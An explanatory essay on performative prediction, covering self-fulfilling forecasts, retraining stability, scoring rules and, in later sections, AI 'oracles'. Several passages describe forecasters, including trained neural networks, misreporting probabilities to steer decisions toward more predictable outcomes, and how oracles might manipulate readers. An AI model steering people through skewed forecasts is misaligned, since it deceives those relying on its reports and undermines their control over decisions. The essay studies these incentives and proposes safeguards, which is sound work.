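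One possible solution, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call "predicting from predictions", is to fit a second model that predicts the outcome from both the features and the old prediction. This often fails because most models are deterministic, so people with the same features always get the same prediction. The records therefore contain no evidence of what would have happened to the same kind of person with a different prediction.

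Suppose x measures how indebted an applicant is, and the bank's old score was simply ŷ = x. The true risk of default, in percent, is 0.6x + 0.4ŷ. Under the old score, an applicant with x = 40 had a 40% risk. Two incorrect formulas fit the old records just as well, but all three give different answers if the bank adopts a new score that is half the old one:

| Formula for the risk of default | Old score, ŷ = 40 | New score, ŷ = 20 |
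|---|---|---|
| 0.6x + 0.4ŷ (true) | 40% | 32% |
| x (the score has no effect) | 40% | 40% |
| ŷ (only the score matters) | 40% | 20% |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that recovering the effect of a deterministic prediction from such records requires further assumptions, and they identify three situations in which recovery is possible.

*The predictions contain some randomness.* If the bank adds random noise to its scores, equally indebted applicants get different scores, and comparing their defaults reveals the effect of the score. Some organisations already add noise to protect privacy. The records support conclusions only about scores an applicant could have received, so small amounts of noise provide little direct evidence about a radically different model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation would currently prevent lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

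*The predictive model is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcome.* Suppose the bank's score is ŷ = x + 0.01x², while the direct effect of debt on default is a straight line. The true risk is then 0.6x + 0.4ŷ = x + 0.004x². The curved part can only come from the score, so dividing 0.004 by 0.01 gives the score's effect, 0.4. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model *overparameterized* and argue that this is common in modern machine learning. But the calculation depends on knowing that the direct effect of debt is a straight line. If that effect is curved, the bank will attribute the curve to its score.

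*The predictions fall into separate categories.* Suppose the bank labels everyone with x above 50 "high risk" and everyone else "low risk". Applicants at 49 and 51 are nearly identical, apart from the label. If 30% of those just below the threshold default and 36% of those just above it do, the label probably adds about 6 percentage points. This estimate assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at 50. It applies only to people near the threshold, unless we also assume that the label affects everyone equally.

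Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on US census data, using people's real features, such as age, education and occupation, and simulated outcomes that depended partly on a model's predictions. They checked how well a second model could predict outcomes after a switch from the first model to a very different one. In each of the three favourable situations, including the old prediction as an input made the second model about as accurate as one trained on data from after the switch. With deterministic predictions from a simple linear model, including the old prediction gave worse results than leaving it out. The second model had put all the weight on the prediction, as in the last formula in the table.

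The researchers built the effects into the data, so the tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in practice. The method also assumes that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome, so it would not suit a navigation app. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing models gradually because the estimates become less reliable as new predictions move further from the old ones.

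They also urge organisations to record the prediction each person received. Many datasets contain only features and outcomes. If a bank has replaced its model several times without keeping the old scores, an analyst can't tell whether a change in defaults came from the borrowers or from the scores.

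## Choosing what a performative prediction should aim at

When a hospital uses a score to decide who gets treatment, each number it might show can lead to a different outcome. The score therefore has no single target, unlike a rain forecast, and whoever builds it must choose what it should aim at. Researchers have proposed three answers.

A *self-consistent forecast* comes true after people have heard it and responded. For example, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of illness fall ill. Most people expect this of a forecast, and anyone can check it by counting outcomes.

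A *steering forecast* is whichever forecast brings about the best outcome, whether or not it comes true. Hospitals predict deaths to prevent them, so a false forecast that leads doctors to save a patient seems better than an accurate one followed by the patient's death.

A counterfactual prediction gives the outcome under each possible action, such as a 70% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs this comparison, and both numbers can be right whichever action the doctor takes.

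### Forecasts that come true once issued

Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that if the response function has no jumps, at least one forecast will still be correct after the public reacts to it. For a single probability, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem.

Let p be the forecast and R(p) the probability that results from announcing it. Suppose R is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the resulting probability jump. The gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, where it equals R(0), or positive at p = 1, where it equals R(1) − 1. Since the gap changes continuously, it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. For that p, R(p) = p, so the forecast matches the probability that results from announcing it.

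Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the same argument with a drawing. Anyone who draws R inside a square, from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil, has to touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Suppose a hospital forecasts readmission for a group of similar patients, and staff arrange more follow-up care when the forecast is higher. The response function is

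R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

Without any extra care, 60% of the patients return. Each 10 points of forecast risk lowers the actual risk by 5 points, so a forecast of p leads to an actual risk of R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Setting R(p) = p gives 1.5p = 0.6, so p = 0.4. If the hospital announces 40%, then 40% of the patients return.

The theorem does not give a method for finding this number. A hospital that did not know R might start with the old rate of 60%, see only 30% return, announce 30% next time and be wrong again. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani recall that this endless series of corrections first led people to think correct public prediction might be impossible. But a correct forecast can exist even if the corrections never lead to it. In the hospital's case they converge on it, because the successive forecasts are 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%,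 and each is half as far from 40% as the one before. If the response function were R(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts would alternate between 60% and 40% forever, even though a forecast of 50% would come true.

There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. If depositors stay calm when they hear that a bank is safe and run when they hear that it will fail, either forecast would come true, and self-consistency gives no reason to prefer the first. In other cases, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

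### Retraining, stability and accuracy

Companies carry out a similar chase when they retrain a model on data that its own use has affected. Perdomo and colleagues describe each round as

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Z is a case, with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, such as squared error. The company collects data produced by the current model, θₜ, and fits the next model to them. A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model, so that it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises

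PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The performatively optimal model has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce. A stable model only needs to have the lowest expected loss when all models are evaluated on the data that the stable model produces.

In the readmission example, the stable forecast is 40%, and its average squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 42.5% does slightly better. It leads to a readmission rate of 38.75%, so it is wrong, but its squared error is 0.23875. The squared error has two parts:

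R(p) × (1 − R(p)) + (R(p) − p)²

The first part comes from not knowing which patients will return, and is largest when half of them do. The second comes from announcing the wrong rate. Raising the forecast to 42.5% prevents some readmissions, which makes outcomes easier to predict, and this gain is larger than the penalty for announcing the wrong rate.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing the loss *learning* (fitting the current data better) and *steering* (changing the data). Moving the prediction from 40% to 42.5% raises the loss on the current data by about 0.0006, but the resulting change in the data lowers the loss by about 0.0019. A model can therefore steer people even when its designers care only about accuracy.

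*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimizing a forecast's error, while accounting for the forecast's influence on the outcome, can push outcomes towards extremes when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose a drug would help 60% of patients if expectations had no effect, but its actual success rate is 0.3 times the announced rate plus 0.7 times 60%. An announcement of 60% would come true, but by the paper's formula, the announcement with the lowest squared error is 67.5%, which raises the success rate to 62.25%. If the announced rate had a weight of 0.5 or more instead of 0.3, the announcement with the lowest squared error would be 100%.

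Whether retraining settles down depends largely on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call D *ε-sensitive* if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if each were a pile of earth, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

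For squared error and a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, meaning that a one-point change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than one point. In the readmission example ε is 0.5, which is why the error halves with each retraining. For R(p) = 1 − p, ε is 1 and retraining never settles. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is missing. They also show that, when the loss is well behaved, the greatest possible distance between stable and optimal models shrinks in proportion to ε.

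A company can test whether a model is stable by retraining it on data from its own use and seeing whether it changes, but this does not test whether the model is optimal, because the data do not show how other models would have done. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data contradicts it even if a better model exists. Finding the better model would require knowing how outcomes respond to many different models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real dataset that records this, and researchers simulate the response instead. Even simple retraining can be slow, since a lender may have to wait years for applicants to adapt to a new credit score, whereas drivers may adjust to a new traffic forecast within hours.

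Choosing different features can make retraining unnecessary. Kulynych (2022), in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability*, shows this for one kind of performativity, when the model's features form a *Markov blanket* of the outcome. Once the variables in a Markov blanket are known, no other variable adds information about the outcome. Another version of the abstract describes the features as those that directly affect the outcome. A model that predicts marks from the number of books in pupils' homes fails once families buy books to raise the predicted mark. Suppose the model uses hours of reading instead, and reading improves marks. If pupils respond by reading more, their marks rise as the model predicts, and retraining changes nothing.

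This works because the features change while their link to the outcome stays the same. It would not help the hospital, because its forecast changes patients' outcomes without changing their features. Restricting a model to causal features to keep it stable may also make it less accurate. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested models on 16 tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, training them in one domain and testing them in another. In every task, models that used all the available features did better than models that used only causal ones. The study did not examine shifts that a model itself causes, so it does not contradict Kulynych.

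### When no single number comes true

The fixed-point theorem does not apply if the response function jumps, and many institutions create a jump by acting only when a score crosses a threshold. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

Suppose 1,000 similar patients are at risk of a serious infection, and a hospital gives preventive treatment to those whose forecast risk is above 0.5. The treatment works well:

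R(p) = 0.7 if p ≤ 0.5, and 0.2 if p > 0.5

Suppose doctors treat patients only when the forecast risk of illness is above 0.5, and that 20% of patients fall ill with treatment and 70% without it. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast above 0.5 leads to treatment, which lowers the risk to 0.2, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 0.7. Retraining on the outcomes makes the forecast alternate between 0.7 and 0.2 forever.

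In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Juan Carlos Perdomo proves that forecasts can still be calibrated if the forecaster randomises. Here, the hospital could give 600 of its 1,000 patients, chosen at random, a forecast of 0.499 and the other 400 a forecast of 0.501. The first group goes untreated and 420 of them fall ill, while the second group is treated and 80 of them fall ill. In total, 500 of the 1,000 patients fall ill, which matches the average forecast of about 0.5.

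The match depends on not separating the two forecasts. Among patients given 0.499, 70% fell ill, and among those given 0.501, only 20% did. Perdomo's guarantee covers tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and such tests treat two very close numbers almost alike. Let c(p) be the weight that a test gives to errors at forecast p. The average weighted error is

0.6 × c(0.499) × (0.7 − 0.499) + 0.4 × c(0.501) × (0.2 − 0.501) ≈ 0.12 × (c(0.499) − c(0.501))

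This shrinks to zero as the two forecasts move closer together.

The hospital does not need to know the response function to find such forecasts. One method that Perdomo describes makes forecasts one at a time and corrects for past errors. For each new patient and each possible forecast p, it adds up past errors (the outcome minus the forecast), giving more weight to patients with similar features and forecasts. A positive total means forecasts near p have been too low, and a negative total means they have been too high. The method picks a p where the total is zero. If the total is positive for every p, it picks 1, and if the total is negative for every p, it picks 0. Each step produces a forecasting rule, so after n patients there are n rules. For each later patient, the hospital picks one of these rules at random and uses its forecast. The calibration error falls roughly in proportion to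 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many patients.

Unlike earlier results on retraining, this one does not require continuity or a limit on sensitivity. It does assume that forecasts change outcomes but not features, and that each person's outcome depends only on their own forecast. For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo also proves that forecasts that pass a suitable set of calibration tests are performatively stable. In the example, half the patients fall ill, so 0.5 is the single number with the lowest squared error on those data.

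But if the hospital gave everybody a forecast above 0.5, it would treat everybody, and 200 patients would fall ill instead of the 500 who do under the calibrated forecasts. Comparing squared errors would not reveal the problem, because a forecast of 0.501 for everybody scores about 0.25, the same as the random mixture.

Calibrated forecasts can also be extremely inaccurate. Perdomo proves this with a different response function:

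R(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

Any forecast the forecaster announces nearly comes true, but none does exactly. An equal random mixture of 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test as closely as one likes, but its squared error is about 0.25, which is about the worst possible here. Announcing 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, for a squared error of 0.01. Announcing 1 would make it happen 99% of the time, for the same error. If the event is a patient's death, accuracy gives no reason to prefer announcing 0 to announcing 1.

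### Choosing a forecast for its effects

With a steering forecast, the designer makes that choice based on the outcome. Mathematically, the designer only has to replace squared error with a loss that measures harm, such as the number of infections. The hospital with the treatment threshold would then announce any number above 0.5. The hospital forecasting readmissions would announce 100% for everybody, since R(1) = 0.1 is the lowest readmission rate it can reach.

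Zezulka and Genin reject both self-consistent and steering forecasts. To argue against self-consistent forecasts, they imagine gamblers betting on which pneumonia patients will die, at a hospital where doctors start using the bets to decide whom to admit. If the gamblers predict a low risk of death for patients with asthma, doctors send those patients home and many die. If the gamblers predict a high risk, doctors treat the patients and most survive. To be right, the gamblers have to predict a middling risk and hope that it leads to middling care.

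This could cause avoidable deaths in the invented pneumonia hospital, which admitted only patients with a forecast risk above 8%. Its patients with asthma had a 5% risk of dying in intensive care and a 20% risk at home. A forecaster could give 80% of them numbers just above 8% and the rest numbers just below. Then 80 of 1,000 would die, which matches the forecast of about 8%. If the hospital admitted them all, 50 would die.

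Aiming only for forecasts that come true also means that nobody sees a self-fulfilling forecast as a problem. If a high score keeps jobseekers out of training and they stay unemployed as a result, the forecast was correct, so there is no error to fix. Zezulka and Genin therefore find little help in the usual philosophical advice to weigh the consequences of possible errors, because that advice doesn't address harm from correct forecasts.

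Their main objection to steering is that people may notice it. They imagine a case in which caseworkers in Graz reserve training places for jobseekers at moderate risk. The modellers want to help more women, so they label more women as moderate risks. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, suspect that they understate the true risks, and start reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men. The steering has changed the response function that the modellers used to choose their forecasts.

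Zezulka and Genin do not measure how often this happens, and some steering might go unnoticed for years. But hospital staff who repeatedly saw a forecast of 100% followed by a readmission rate of 10% would soon stop believing the forecasts, which would then no longer prompt the extra care that had kept patients out of hospital.

Steering also requires someone to decide beforehand which outcome is best. In the employment case, some officials want to help the people at highest risk, while others want the largest total reduction in unemployment. A modeller who builds one of these goals into the scores settles the dispute for them, and officials who disagree cannot use the scores to argue their case.

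A more open approach is to train a model to recommend actions directly. *Decision-focused learning* adjusts a model to improve the results of decisions rather than the accuracy of predictions. Nobody is misled, because the output is plainly a recommendation, but it may leave out information that people need. Zezulka and Genin describe two caseworkers arguing about whether to train a jobseeker called Wallace. He is on one caseworker's list of the 100 neediest people but not on the other's list of the 100 people who would benefit most from training. Neither list shows whether Wallace is the 101st-best candidate and would benefit almost as much as the people above him, or would not benefit at all.

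### A prediction for each action

Zezulka and Genin think the trouble comes from predicting the wrong thing. The statement "this patient is at high risk" could mean that the patient needs help urgently or that help would be useless. They distinguish four readings, shown here with invented numbers:

| Meaning | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High risk unless you treat | 70% | 20% |
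| High risk whatever you do | 70% | 70% |
| Low risk whatever you do | 5% | 5% |
| Low risk unless you treat | 5% | 20% |

An ordinary statistical forecast estimates the patient's risk if doctors proceed as usual, which is different from all four statements in the table. Such a forecast suits a gambler or an insurer, who has no say in the treatment. A doctor choosing a treatment may mistake it for one of the four. In the pneumonia case, "low risk with the usual intensive care" sounded like "low risk whatever you do".

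For the hospital with the treatment threshold, a counterfactual prediction would be 70% without treatment and 20% with it. The jump no longer matters, because both numbers stay the same whether the hospital treats everybody, nobody or a random 40%. The prediction still affects the outcome by influencing whether doctors treat the patient, but the predictor does not have to anticipate their choice.

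People with different goals can use the same estimates. If training would cut Wallace's risk of long-term unemployment from 70% to 40%, one caseworker can see that he is in need and the other can see that training would help him a lot. If it would cut the risk only from 70% to 69%, they may still disagree about what matters, even though they agree about what would happen. In Zezulka and Genin's Swiss simulation, putting high-risk people first did not raise overall unemployment, which suggests that some apparent conflicts between goals disappear once people see such estimates.

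Zezulka and Genin's argument is strong when somebody has to choose an action for each person. But it depends on accurate estimates, which, without an experiment, require causal assumptions that the records alone cannot confirm.

A mistake in a counterfactual prediction may also be hard to discover. Suppose the true risk without treatment is 25%, but the hospital estimated 70% because the untreated patients in its records were unusually frail. It treats everybody, 20% fall ill as predicted, and nobody learns that the treatment prevents 5 infections per 100 patients rather than 50. Counting outcomes can show whether a self-consistent forecast came true, but it can check a counterfactual prediction only for the action taken.

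Because of such difficulties, Grote and Buchholz, whom Zezulka and Genin cite, argue for keeping ordinary forecasts and point to decisions for which these forecasts are enough, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Zezulka and Genin agree that such decisions exist, but cite case studies by Sharma and Wilder in which choosing people by the estimated effect of helping them usually worked better than choosing by predicted risk. When the estimated effects are too uncertain to use, labelling an ordinary forecast "risk under the care patients usually receive" would at least avoid suggesting that the care makes no difference.

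### Forecasts that move a whole population

Counterfactual predictions for individuals work less well when one person's outcome depends on what happens to others, as when jobseekers compete for the same jobs. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a school with limited resources, where giving one pupil more help may leave less for another.

The problem is greater for published forecasts, because many people can act on the same forecast. Zezulka and Genin limit their proposal to predictions about individuals, and exclude the diffuse effects of forecasts on whole populations. In the concert example, the forecast "40 minutes by the main road, 24 by the country road" is correct for any one of the 1,000 drivers if the others stay on the main road. But if all of them act on it, the country road takes 44 minutes.

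A self-consistent forecast works better here. An announcement of 35 minutes comes true, so it doesn't mislead drivers. The navigation service can also find that number by watching the traffic, without a causal model of each driver.

But 35 minutes is not the best result for drivers as a group. Counting the 200 cars that always use the country road, here are the total driving times for all 1,200 drivers:

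| Concert drivers on the country road | Time by country road | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 minutes | 44,800 minutes |
| 300 | 30 minutes | 43,000 minutes |
| 550 | 35 minutes | 44,250 minutes |
| 1,000 | 44 minutes | 52,800 minutes |

Total travel time is lowest when 300 concert drivers take the country road. To achieve this with a public forecast, the service would have to announce more than 35 minutes for the country road, which would then take 30. This would save an average of about a minute per driver compared with the self-consistent forecast, but drivers who noticed the exaggeration might stop trusting the service. The service could instead recommend the country road to 300 drivers and truthfully tell them that it will take 30 minutes. It would still have to justify choosing those 300, since everyone else's trip would take ten minutes longer.

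The table is also a set of counterfactual predictions, but for the whole group of drivers. It is useful to somebody who can control how many cars take each road, such as the police officer directing traffic out of the car park. A single driver cannot choose a row. Similarly, a government can use estimates of epidemic cases with and without a lockdown, because it decides whether to have one. But if the estimate without a lockdown frightens people into staying at home, publishing it changes the number of cases there would be without a lockdown. The modellers then also need to predict the public's response, which is the problem that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon began with.

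## Rewarding accuracy when forecasts have effects

A hospital might choose a steering forecast on purpose. It might also get one by accident, because the usual ways of rewarding accuracy can give a forecaster an incentive to change the outcome.

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, such as a forecaster's bonus or the error that a neural network is trained to reduce. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can do no better on average than to report the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p, the expected squared error is

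q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The reported probability p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals the believed probability q. A forecaster who believes 30% but reports 40% adds 0.01 to the expected error. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers train language models with a version of it.

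When the forecast affects the outcome, q depends on p, and the forecaster can reduce q(1 − q) too. For the hospital whose readmission rate is R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the expected squared error of announcing p is

R(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − R(p)) × p² = 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p²

This is lowest at p = 1.7/4 = 0.425, which is why 42.5% scored better than the self-consistent forecast of 40%, even though only 38.75% of patients then return. A small misreport improves the score because its penalty grows with the square of the error, while the outcome shifts in proportion to the change in the forecast.

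### How far the best-scoring report can stray

The problem extends beyond squared error. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper rule sometimes favours a false forecast over the only one that would come true. They also show that, for a smooth response function drawn at random from a suitably broad family, the best-scoring forecast almost never comes true exactly, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%.

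The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Let L be the most that the outcome's probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive becomes

|R(p) − p| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|

In the readmission example, L is 0.5 and the best-scoring forecast is 7.5 points from 50%, so its error can be at most 3.75 points, and its actual error equals that limit. If L were 0.1, no best-scoring forecast could be wrong by more than 5 points.

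When there are two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but any rule that does so must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given L. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast under the quadratic score was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

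Scoring rules also favour some true forecasts over others. A forecast that comes true has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and falls towards zero at either extreme. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper's response function gives these results:

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
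|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts come true. The score ranks 60% last and treats 10% and 90% as equally good, though the bank probably survives at 10% and probably fails at 90%. If the forecaster may also make forecasts that don't come true, the best choice is to announce that a run is certain, which makes one almost certain.

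One solution is to stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. Ordinary retraining does this because it treats the outcomes of the previous forecast as fixed. It may still settle on a forecast of a bank run, depending on where it starts, but not because a run is easy to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues find something similar in prediction markets, where, if each trader has little weight, prices end up close to a forecast that comes true.

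### Asking for a forecast under each action

In some cases no forecast matches the risk that results from it, and the best-scoring forecast is disastrous. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring forecast for them is exactly 70%. They then don't get the extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected squared error is 0.13. If the forecast were just above 70%, they would get the care and only 20% would die, but the expected squared error would be about 0.41.

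The unit could instead ask for a *conditional forecast*, which gives the risk under each action. Here, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Climate scientists do the same when they forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) work out when a correct conditional forecast exists. If all we know is which variables affect which, such a forecast is certain to exist only if it gives no further information about the outcome once we know the action. This condition fails if a grim forecast discourages patients from taking their medicine. It also fails if doctors act partly on symptoms missing from the records, because changing the forecast then changes which kinds of patients get the care.

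Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may have a reason not to give it. If it honestly forecasts a 20% risk with extra care, the unit provides the care, and the forecast's expected error is 0.16. If it claims that the risk is 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the unit withholds the care, and the expected error falls to 0.09 because an outcome that happens 90% of the time is easier to predict. Nobody finds out that the 95% was false, because no patient gets the care. Conditioning on the action removes the forecast's influence on what happens after the choice, but the forecaster can still influence the choice.

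Boeken and colleagues prove that when some outcomes are easier to predict than others, no ordinary scoring rule can in general stop a forecaster from scoring better by misreporting to steer people toward a more predictable outcome. The forecast may even be wrong about the action people take. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which an outcome has a 50% probability under one action and 25% under the other. A truthful report leads people to take the first action, and its expected squared error is 0.25. Reporting 40% for both actions leads people to take the second, and the error falls to 0.21.

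There are several fixes, each with a drawback. The unit could pay the forecaster for every patient who survives. This removes any reason to discourage good care, but if the correct forecast with care is 20%, a forecast of 30% would earn just as much. To reward accuracy too, Boeken and colleagues add a bonus small enough that it never outweighs the difference in results between actions. Someone still has to put a value on every outcome, which is easy for survival but much harder for most decisions.

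They also propose scoring only the avoidable part of the error, (p − q)², by comparing forecasts with the observed frequency in a group of cases and correcting for chance. Forecasters then score no better on easy outcomes than on hard ones. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about the extra care, but is not penalized if the lie prevents everyone from receiving it.

Randomising the action solves that problem. As Hudson recounts, Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts for every action by giving each some chance of being chosen. One way is to divide the error by the probability of the action taken, so that errors on rare actions count for more. An honest forecaster's expected weighted error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, however likely each action is. Claiming 95% instead of 20% adds 0.56 to it. But the unit would have to deny some patients care that it believes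 would save them, and if it did so very rarely, it would need many patients to learn anything.

### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson proposes scoring two forecasters jointly. Each receives its own score minus the other's, so whatever one gains the other loses. The decision-maker takes the action that has the most favourable forecast from either forecaster.

If both forecasters are honest about the intensive care patients, both net scores are zero whether or not the patients get extra care. Neither can gain by making deaths more predictable, because the rival's score would improve just as much. If both claim that the risk of death with extra care is 95%, either can gain by switching to the true figure of 20%. The unit then provides the care, and the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.16 while the other's is 0.72, so the honest forecaster's expected net score is 0.56. Exaggerating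 how well patients do without the care also fails, because the unit would withhold the care and an honest rival would score better.

Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can do better by changing its own report, the decision-maker takes the action it would take if it knew the truth, and both forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proof makes the strong assumption that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasts for actions not taken may also be somewhat wrong, unless the decision-maker randomises among the actions it would find acceptable.

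In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks with and without competition between two versions of the same model. Without competition, and with credit for influencing the choice, the model's forecasts across all actions improved at first and then became much less accurate, while the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. These are small artificial problems designed so that manipulation would be rewarded. They show that the method can work, but not that it would work on a hospital's records.

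### Conditional prediction markets

An organisation can also get conditional forecasts from a betting market. For example, one contract could pay $1 if a firm makes a profit next year, but count only if the board fires the chief executive. If the board doesn't, everyone gets their money back. A matching contract counts only if the chief executive stays. The two prices seem to show whether firing the chief executive would help.

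They may show something else. Suppose half of such firms are in trouble that only their boards can see. Boards fire the chief executive in 80% of troubled firms and 20% of sound ones, and firing always raises the chance of a profit by 10 points:

| Chance of a profit | Chief executive fired | Chief executive kept |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled firm | 30% | 20% |
| Sound firm | 80% | 70% |
| What traders should pay | 40 cents | 60 cents |
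| If a coin toss decided | 55 cents | 45 cents |

The traders are right to pay 40 and 60 cents. Four in five of the firms that fire their chief executive are in trouble, so a firing is evidence that the firm is in trouble, even though the firing itself helps. The prices estimate P(profit | fired), but the board needs P(profit | do(fired)). This is the same confounding as in the vaccination example, and it would remain even if the traders were more skilled.

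The board could fix this by promising to decide one case in twenty by lottery and to count only the bets on those cases. The lottery's result doesn't depend on hidden trouble, so the prices should move to 55 and 45 cents. However, the board must then sometimes fire a good chief executive, and traders have less reason to do research because their bets will probably be refunded.

A board could also base its decision solely on the closing prices. Its private information would then affect the choice only through the market. But a trader able to move the prices might profit from swaying the choice, like Hudson's single forecaster.

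### AI systems built only to predict

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful systems, called *oracles*, that only answer questions. An oracle's answers can still affect the world, so how its developers reward accuracy matters.

A system trained only on past events, which no forecast can change, might still come to exploit its influence on future ones. Hudson lists ways this could happen. The system might search for the answer with the best expected score, or carry habits learned from historical data into a setting where its answers have effects. Selection can also lead to this behavior. A company that runs many forecasting models and keeps those with the best records may keep the ones whose forecasts happen to make outcomes predictable, though nobody trained them to do this.

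*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a *counterfactual oracle*, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, a device erases the answer before anyone sees it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

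Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Once investors saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones stayed high. (A forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but the network had no reason to find it.)

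This kind of answer is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, as the 2014 Ebola projection may have been. But the method limits which questions people can ask, because a machine must be able to check the answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to give the treatment even when the answer has been erased. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

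Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody has read it, which is no longer the reader's world. A founder who asks about her company's chances wants to know what will happen now that she and her investors have heard the answer. But 10%, 80% and 90% might each come true if announced, and a capable system could learn to choose whichever leads to the outcome it favours.

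Heitzig proposes that a fixed rule determine the set of probabilities the oracle reports. For simple questions, and under a condition on how people respond, this set is an interval between the probability if the oracle says nothing and the probability that repeated correction would reach. If those were 30% and 40%, the oracle would answer "30% to 40%". This leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but makes its answer vaguer. The proposal assumes an honest estimate of how people would react to every possible answer, so a system that could skew those estimates could still move the interval.

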